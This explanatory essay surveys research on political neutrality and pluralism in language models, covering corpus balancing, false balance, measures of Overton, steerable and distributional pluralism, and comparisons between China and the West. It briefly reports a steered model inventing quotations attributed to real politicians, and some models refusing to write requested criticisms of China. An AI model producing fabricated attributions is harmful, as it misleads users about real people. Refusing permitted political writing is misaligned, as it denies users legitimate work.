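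Documents also differ in how many people read them, and developers could adjust for this in opposite ways and still call the result balanced by readers. Suppose 50 left-leaning articles have 100 readers each and 50 right-leaning articles have 1,000 each. A developer could include ten copies of each right-leaning article to reflect what people read, or ten copies of each left-leaning article to give both sides the same total readership.

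The philosophy paper *What is Neutrality?* (2014) argues that debates about the state have concentrated on exclusive neutrality, which keeps religious and cultural expression out of public life, and have neglected proportional and compensatory neutrality. Applied to a corpus, exclusive neutrality would remove political text, proportional neutrality would represent groups according to their size, and compensatory neutrality would give extra weight to disadvantaged groups, such as those that publish little.

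Vote share is a more official measure of size. A party with 55% of the vote would get 55% of the political text, and its share would change after the next election even if nobody had made a new argument. This method also ignores people who can't vote, and it doesn't work where elections aren't free.

Balancing by country would change Western corpora most. C4, the English corpus from 2019, had 34 pages hosted in India for every 1,000 hosted in the United States. India has about four times as many people, so weighting by population would count each Indian page more than 100 times as heavily as an American one. The same rule would give China a much larger share, but part of the extra text would be official propaganda, and the corpus could still leave out views that governments suppress.

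Any of these methods could reduce a slant if people agreed on how to measure it, but none of them checks whether the documents are true.

### When the evidence favours one side

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. False balance often begins with a journalist's honest wish to be fair, which interest groups can exploit to spread doubt and delay political action. One of the paper's examples is a report that treats Barack Obama's birthplace as something he "says", as if the question were still open.

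A model trained to give both sides equal space could routinely produce false balance. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer that insists on equal amounts from each may have to include more misinformation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists both false balance and the opposite mistake, false consensus, in which a writer presents one side's view as common sense without evidence that most people share it.

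Many disputes involve both a factual question and a question of values. Stray and colleagues therefore asked people whether they favoured carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. A model can state that human activity is warming the climate and still present several views on who should pay to limit it. Separating the two kinds of question reduces the conflict between truth and balance, but somebody has to decide which questions the evidence has settled.

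### Which questions should stay open?

Teachers face the same decision. Hand (2025), in *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?*, distinguishes directive teaching, which guides pupils towards a correct answer, from non-directive teaching, which presents the possible answers as impartially as the teacher can. Under his "epistemic criterion", teachers should be non-directive on a question if, and only if, people can reasonably hold contrary views on it. The criterion applies to moral questions as well as scientific ones.

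Hand defended the criterion in a 2008 article, and preferred it to a behavioural and a political one, according to *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a study guide to the article. A behavioural criterion would treat a question as open whenever people actually disagree about it. Hand objected that this would make consensus the proper basis for belief, in place of evidence and argument (quoted in Tillson's *When to teach for belief*, 2017).

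Hand gives two main reasons for his own criterion. If teachers don't endorse a conclusion that has decisive support, pupils may learn that evidence doesn't matter. And if teachers persuade pupils of something that the evidence doesn't settle, they must have used some non-rational means. Tillson rejects both reasons, arguing that pupils may assume the teacher wants them to work out the answer, and that a teacher can give good reasons for a view even when other views are also reasonable.

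Tillson applies the criterion only to claims where being wrong could seriously harm people. In his example, a smoker with lung cancer asks why nobody told him that smoking causes it, and his doctor replies, "you never asked". Tillson thinks people who know such facts have a duty to volunteer them. For a model, this would mean correcting a dangerous false belief even when the user hadn't asked about it.

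Other critics would change the criterion or the style of teaching:

- Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy would keep a question open if it is live in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms, even if the evidence has settled it. This protects teachers from taking sides in a current political fight. But it also lets a party reopen any question by adding it to its platform.
- Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which view seems most reasonable, gives the reasons, and asks pupils to consider why it might be wrong. A model could easily write in this way. Tillson worries that sustained advocacy can still push pupils towards a belief, whatever the teacher intends.

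For most subjects, teachers and models both have to rely on experts. Tillson thinks teachers generally need expert consensus before they teach a claim as true. A book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* similarly argues that teachers should not stay neutral on evolution or global warming, where the public is divided but experts largely agree.

Appeals to "the facts" may also hide a political choice. *The Politics of Post-Truth* argues that talk of a post-truth era treats opponents as people who don't care about truth, when they may disagree because politics is complex. Such talk can itself be used to attack opponents. Selection is a subtler problem because, as Stray notes, it is possible to deceive people using only true facts. If a model's answer included only the fall in poverty expected from a $15 minimum wage, or only the expected job losses, it would contain a genuine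 official estimate either way.

Agreement among sources can also be artificial. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak, nearly all the articles about the disease in Chinese newspapers were scripted, so a model that counted sources would have found near-unanimous support for the official account. Consensus is good evidence only if people who disagreed could have said so. Both Hand's criterion and Tillson's narrower version depend on that condition, and a model can't verify it just by counting documents.

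### Eight approximations and what they cost

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the models in use.

| Approximation | How it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer. | Users get no help, even with harmless questions or questions about their rights. |
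| Avoidance | The model offers a related fact. | The reply may confuse users, and the fact may sound like an endorsement. |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views. | Answers get long, weak claims can look strong, and someone has to define "reasonable". |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted. | The answer can still influence or harm people. |
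| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike. | It can't adapt to the user, and its answers may all share a slant. |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics. | It reinforces users' biases, and separate versions take computing power and storage. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases. | The biases remain, and can still sway users who know about them. |
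| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants. | Users may face contradictory answers, too much information and unsafe models. |

Fisher and colleagues rate each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it gives the user. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. The only methods they rate as safe are refusal, avoidance and uniform neutrality, and these are also the only ones they say deny users control. By their ratings, a developer has to choose between protecting users from slanted or harmful answers and letting them decide what they see.

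Reflective neutrality and both kinds of transparency may be worth using, but they are better described as alternatives to neutrality than as approximations of it. Fisher and colleagues rate all three as failing on fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. That is very close to their definition of neutrality. Under reflective neutrality, a model that agrees with every user may have no average lean, but it takes a side in each conversation. Transparency helps people deal with a slant without making the model more neutral.

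The right method also depends on the question. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to answer questions about universal human rights directly, without presenting several sides. In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 68.8% of its answers to these questions, while GPT-4o mostly answered directly. The models are now old, and GPT-4o also classified the answers, with humans checking only a small sample. But the result illustrates that presenting several views, which suits a dispute about taxes, can create false balance on basic rights.

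### Open data instead of neutrality

If people can't agree on a baseline, openness may matter more than neutrality. A developer that publishes its training text lets critics judge it by their own standards rather than the developer's. For example, a conservative can count articles from left-leaning newspapers, and a Taiwanese researcher can search for Beijing's official phrases.

Ceron and colleagues come close to this view. They want policymakers to require transparency about training data, because outsiders can use the data to understand and monitor a model's behaviour, but they don't rank openness above neutrality. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's leanings on separate dimensions, such as economic and social issues, along with possible sources of bias in its data and among the people who built it. They recommend different labels for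 different countries, which would avoid the problem in the healthcare example, but they leave open who should write the labels.

Openness has a practical advantage over a promise of neutrality, because outsiders can check whether a developer has published its training data. It also helps researchers, who could count state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public dataset, but could only infer what closed commercial models had learned from.

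Publishing a model's training corpus doesn't change the answers users receive, and very few users could examine trillions of tokens. The corpus also explains only part of the model's behaviour unless the developer publishes the post-training data and system prompts too. An open model can still be slanted. The developer of Olmo 3 published its training data, which allowed researchers to establish that the text leans left.

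## Can one model represent several sides of a dispute?

A model that isn't neutral can still be useful to people on every side of a dispute if it states each side's view well. Language models have some of this ability, because people who disagree with one another wrote their training text. Researchers have tested this ability much more thoroughly on disputes between American parties than on disputes between countries.

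### A corpus has many authors

The argument that one model can hold many viewpoints has five steps:

1. A corpus contains documents by many authors, who disagree with one another.
2. Most authors are fairly consistent within a document. A writer who begins by calling taxation theft is unlikely to end by asking for higher public spending.
3. The beginning of a document therefore gives clues about its author, and these clues help to predict the rest.
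4. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text better, so the model learns what different kinds of author tend to write and how to recognise them.
5. A prompt works like the beginning of a document. Changing the prompt changes which kind of author the model imitates.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, none of which named its author. After five statements, Andreas could identify the type of author from the network's internal values 98% of the time. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, no method could do better, because one in 16 articles by authors who believe both sets would start with five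 statements from the same set by chance. When Andreas started the network from the average internal values for one type of author, it wrote text of that type 89% of the time.

Andreas describes a similar result with real text, which is less tidy. Other researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single value inside the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive, and changing that value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

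If the argument is right, a base model has no single belief about a disputed policy, and the beliefs it expresses are those of the writers it imitates. It can continue a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian one, and pretraining favours one over the other only according to how often each kind of text follows a given opening. The imitation may still be poor. Pretraining minimises the average prediction error over the whole corpus, so a view that appears in one document in a million hardly affects the result, and the model may learn only a crude version of it.

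A prompt can also select a perspective the user did not intend. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue that any use of a model selects some perspective. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT questionnaires about values after short conversations on unrelated subjects, such as chess, grammar or jokes. The subject of the conversation changed the scores on all ten personal values and all six cultural values. Writing the questions as computer code also changed the scores. A model's answers in one setting are therefore a poor guide to the views it will express in another.

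### Political viewpoints inside the network

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, later looked for political viewpoints in the internal values of three larger open-weight models. They asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, then used these values to predict the politicians' positions on the liberal–conservative scale that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. They fitted a simple formula on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. Predictions from the best single component of each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the politicians' positions on the scale, and combining 32 components raised this slightly.

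Much of that figure comes from party membership. If the parties are equally large and their scores don't overlap, a formula that separated them perfectly but ordered each party's members at random would score 0.75. The higher result suggests that the models also represent some differences within each party. The same formulas, fitted only on politicians, also ranked news outlets when a model imitated the outlets' style (0.80 for Llama 2). Adjusting the components made the models' text more liberal or more conservative.

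A political role can change how a model represents ordinary words, as well as its opinions about policy. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and compared how they represented 9,493 common words. In the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, how "liberal" a word was had almost no correlation with how "good" it was when there were no instructions (0.02). In the liberal role, words closer to "liberal" were closer to "good" (0.75), and in the conservative role, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). Classifiers that read the model's internal activations to detect true statements also gave politically slanted results on controversial claims.

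The differences between the two roles were similar across the eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between word embeddings trained on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (0.64). This resemblance supports the fourth step of the argument because it connects the viewpoints that a prompt selects with how partisan authors write.

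A model can switch sides convincingly and still misrepresent them. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern of internal numerical values in Llama 3.1 8B that separated Republicans from Democrats. Tam then pushed the pattern left or right while the model completed 150 political sentences. For "Medicare for All would", pushing left produced praise for a fairer system, while pushing right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" and a quotation attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Tam could find no source for this quotation or for others that the model attributed to real people.

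These inventions appeared when Tam altered the model's internal values, so ordinary prompts may produce fewer of them. The method also didn't always produce the intended side. For example, the model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. After Tam removed the pattern, some answers were on the left and others on the right, which suggests that one adjustable scale doesn't capture all of a model's politics.

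Most of this research concerns American politics. Nourji (2026) extends the research to the European Parliament in a student thesis and calls it an open question whether models represent other political systems in a similar way.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

Having many viewpoints available doesn't determine which ones a user should see. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from whichever viewpoint the user asks for. With distributional pluralism, across many answers, a model gives each view as often as a chosen population does.

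Suppose that 55% of a population want to raise the minimum wage to $15, 35% want to keep it at $7.25, and 10% want to abolish it. The three kinds of model would respond as follows:

| Kind of pluralism | What the user gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that explains all three positions | Supporters of each position find their view in it |
| Steerable | The case for abolition, if the user asks for that viewpoint | Supporters of abolition recognise the case as theirs |
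| Distributional | One position per answer | Out of 100 answers, about 55 favour a rise, 35 the present wage and 10 abolition |

The usual score for an Overton answer is its coverage:

coverage = positions in the answer that people hold / all positions that people hold

An answer that explains only the first two positions has a coverage of 2/3, or 0.67. Weighting each position by its number of supporters raises the score to 0.90. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend also measuring validity, the share of positions in the answer that people actually hold. An answer with all three positions and a fourth that nobody holds has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.75. Coverage alone doesn't penalise invented positions, so it could make a model that adds them seem more pluralistic than it is.

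For distributional pluralism, researchers need a distance between two sets of percentages. A simple one is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

distance = ½ × (sum of |model's share − population's share| over all positions)

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

| Model's answers | Raise | Keep | Abolish | Distance from the population |
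|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the population | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0 |
| Always the most popular view | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.23 |
| No support for abolition | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Too much support for abolition | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.10 |

The last two models have the same score, although one never expresses a view that a tenth of the population holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise researchers to check separately for missing views. The formula also doesn't account for how far apart the positions are. Moving ten points from "raise" to "keep" changes the score as much as moving them from "raise" to "abolish". With the Wasserstein distance, which some studies of ordered survey answers use, the second move would count twice as much.

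To score a steerable model, researchers need evidence about the group or viewpoint it is asked to represent. Suppose shop owners divide 20%, 50% and 30%, and the model's default answers match the whole population, which puts them at a distance of 0.35 from the shop owners' answers. If a request to answer as a shop owner changes the model's shares to 30%, 45% and 25%, the distance falls to 0.10. If the same request makes every answer call for abolition, the distance rises to 0.70, so the model has responded strongly to the request but represents real shop owners less accurately than before.

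These aims can conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that always explains all three positions gives everyone the same answer, so its answers can't vary in proportion to the population's views. If a model's answers did match those proportions, one user in ten would get only the case for abolition. It is also unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

A model can match the opinions of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group support a proposal. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets overall support right, at 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

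### How many views does an answer cover?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of Overton pluralism. In the study, 1,208 Americans assessed eight models on 60 questions about politics, work, religion and other subjects. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well each model's response represented their view, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. A response counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

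The average coverage was 0.39, which would mean satisfying two or three groups on gun control, where the researchers found six distinct views. Weighting each view by its number of supporters raised the average to 0.48. Satisfying only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, which only DeepSeek V3 exceeded. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes it harder to reach an average of 4.

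DeepSeek V3 did best overall but had the lowest unweighted score on the 15 most political questions. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Only about 60 people assessed each question, so the rating for a view held by 5% depends on about three people.

People in a separate study tended to judge the models that covered more views as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison included only seven models, so this could be due to chance. But coverage and perceived neutrality can differ, since a vague, centrist answer may seem neutral while leaving out most of what people believe.

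Combining models improves coverage. The score rose to 0.69 when a view counted as covered if at least one of the eight models represented it well, though about a third of the views would still be missing. The 0.69 figure is optimistic because it takes the best of eight attempts for each view, and a single answer that combined them might satisfy each group less.

*Modular Pluralism*, a system from 2024, combines a general model with smaller models for particular communities, and another model merges their contributions into one answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that its evaluation mostly relied on automatic checks for values or on judgments of which of two answers was more pluralistic, so it doesn't show what share of people's views the system covers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for the same result by training one small model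 to give several views directly, without a separate model to merge them.

Coverage can also look better than it is if researchers count topics instead of viewpoints. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. Gemini 2.5, writing as different personas, covered 98% of the topics people raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the complete perspectives. A model writing about the minimum wage could similarly mention jobs, prices and poverty without presenting the case for abolition as its supporters would.

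*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer views when the user had revealed a belief. This is a serious weakness, because people with firm opinions may have the most to learn from other views.

### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They don't say what share of the population is significant. If the threshold in the minimum wage example were 15%, abolition would no longer count as reasonable, and an answer that covered the other two positions would score 1 instead of 0.67.

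The score also depends on how researchers divide up the positions, even if nobody's opinion changes. An answer that presents only the case for raising the wage covers one of three positions and scores 0.33. If researchers split that position into a rise to $12 and a rise to $15, an answer that presented only those two would cover two of four positions and score 0.50.

One way to choose which views a model represents is to let the public decide. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, participants' votes determined the groups, so neither the researchers nor a developer had to list the acceptable opinions. But this method can create false balance by including a false belief that enough people share, and it would produce different groups in another country. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models also state how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that models were not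 yet good at this. Doing so would help readers distinguish a popular view from one backed by evidence.

### Simulated groups and caricatures

Much of the evidence on steerable and distributional pluralism comes from attempts to simulate survey respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced "silicon samples", in which a model answers as a set of invented people with realistic backgrounds. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of real survey participants, including their party, race, gender, age and income. Choosing descriptions that match the electorate corrects for web authors being unrepresentative of the population.

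In one test, GPT-3 and people each listed four words that describe Democrats or Republicans. Another 2,873 people, who didn't know who or what had written each list, thought that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans. This shows that GPT-3's lists were believable, though believable lists can still be stereotypes.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set a harder test by comparing complete distributions of answers. They asked nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. Most models came modestly closer to a group when told to answer as one of its members, but the groups they represented worst by default were still poorly represented. When it reflected the views of Joe Biden's supporters, one post-trained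 model gave him an approval rating above 99%, although even a politician's supporters are rarely so unanimous.

Later research found the same two weaknesses. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) summarises evidence that simulated answers vary less than real ones, and that simulated members of minority groups tend to become caricatures. The results also depend on whether researchers read the probability that a model gives to each answer or ask the model to state the percentages itself. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often these two methods give different results for a group's most likely answer. If they differ, a model could contain roughly accurate information about how a group divides and still answer like a stereotype of it.

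Better information about a group may reduce caricature. Wu and Bodhwani consider people's actual answers to other questions stronger evidence than a label such as "Republican", because the answers can show where members of a group disagree. They also recommend asking questions on which groups hold similar views, since a model that invents differences there is relying on stereotypes. Caricature matters less to a user who wants the best case for a policy. A model can give a good explanation of the arguments for abolishing the minimum wage even if it is wrong about how many shop owners accept them.

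### Does post-training remove viewpoints?

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether post-training makes models less representative. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in several countries. The table shows the distance from Americans' answers, using a measure (the Jensen–Shannon distance) on which 0 means that the distributions are identical:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
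|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

All four moved further from the American public's answers. The post-trained models also concentrated on fewer answers, as we would expect if reinforcement learning had strengthened whichever answer earned slightly more reward.

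In 2024, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offered a more favourable explanation for free-text answers. It found that post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer answers that combine information from several of the base model's shorter ones. In the minimum wage example, a base model might favour a rise in 55 of 100 answers, while the finished assistant explains all three positions every time, so its answers vary less but each gives the user more information.

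This can't explain the multiple-choice results, because a model that has to choose one option can't combine several. Coverage of 0.39 also suggests that assistants combine only some of the available views. But post-training evidently doesn't erase the others, since the models in Kozlowski and colleagues' study had all been post-trained and a single sentence still changed how they represented political words.

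When the user doesn't choose a side, a model still has a default position, and *POW* (2025) again found that for most models it was on the left. The study also gave each model different roles and measured how much of a political map, with an economic and a social scale, the model covered. One model covered 6% and OpenThinker covered 53%, though OpenThinker favoured authoritarian positions. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 24 models that could be steered to any part of the political spectrum, so a model's range may depend partly on how researchers steer it.

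Some positions are especially hard to change with prompts. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that none of their prompting methods changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar or on what the paper calls "the oppression of Palestinians". Grok-3-mini kept its positions most consistently under different prompts, and Mistral-7B least consistently.

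Developers can make the default an answer that covers several views, so that a user who hasn't chosen a side doesn't get only one.

### Does it work across China and the West?

A model can't be trained on views that censors delete before a crawler arrives. Wu and Bodhwani point out that reweighting a model's answers can't restore a view that none of them contains. Text in another language can sometimes fill the gap. A user can also paste a banned essay into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. Neither method helps with a local grievance that nobody recorded.

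A model may refuse to present one side of a dispute even when text arguing for that side exists. In Quelle and colleagues' test, DeepSeek's models usually failed to write the requested criticisms of China, but GLM 5.2, from another Chinese developer, nearly always wrote them. A model's country of origin therefore doesn't determine whether it will state a foreign critic's case.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese-made models contain American viewpoints. The eight models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested included two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and the differences between the liberal and conservative roles were similar across all eight. But Chinese developers also train on English text, so this doesn't show what a model could learn about American politics from Chinese text alone.

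*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison, although it measures cultural values and not political positions. It gave models a cultural survey, with and without instructions to adopt a particular country's culture, and calculated how far their answers were from those of real populations:

| Model | Culture in the prompt | Distance from the US | Distance from China |
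|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | 52 | 258 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 143 | 180 |
| GPT-5 | None | 87 | 237 |
| GPT-5 | China | 262 | 181 |
| GPT-5 | Iran | 272 | 84 |

By default, both models were much closer to the United States than to China, even though a Chinese company developed DeepSeek. The Chinese prompt reduced DeepSeek's distance from China by 30% and GPT-5's by 24%, but DeepSeek remained closer to the United States. GPT-5 came much closer to China when the prompt named Iran. It had evidently moved away from American values without reaching Chinese ones, the same kind of unfaithful steering as in the shop owner example.

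These studies don't show whether a model can state a position from the other country in terms that people who hold it accept. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked only people in the United States. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research available up to 14 October 2026 and found no study of Overton pluralism by country or region that met their criteria. The earlier comparisons of Chinese and English answers measure which government a model's answers favour, and answers can favour a government while explaining its supporters' reasons badly.

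Researchers could test this by asking models for the strongest cases for and against Beijing's policy on Taiwan, then having supporters of each position in mainland China and in Taiwan rate how well the answers represented their views. They should run the test in more than one language, because Alali and colleagues found that models tend to support the side whose language the user writes in. The raters should also include people in China who disagree with both their government and its Western critics, since these people's views may be rare in the training text of either country. However, some participants in China might be afraid to reject the official line, so a high rating there could mean that a model had learned that line rather than what people believe.
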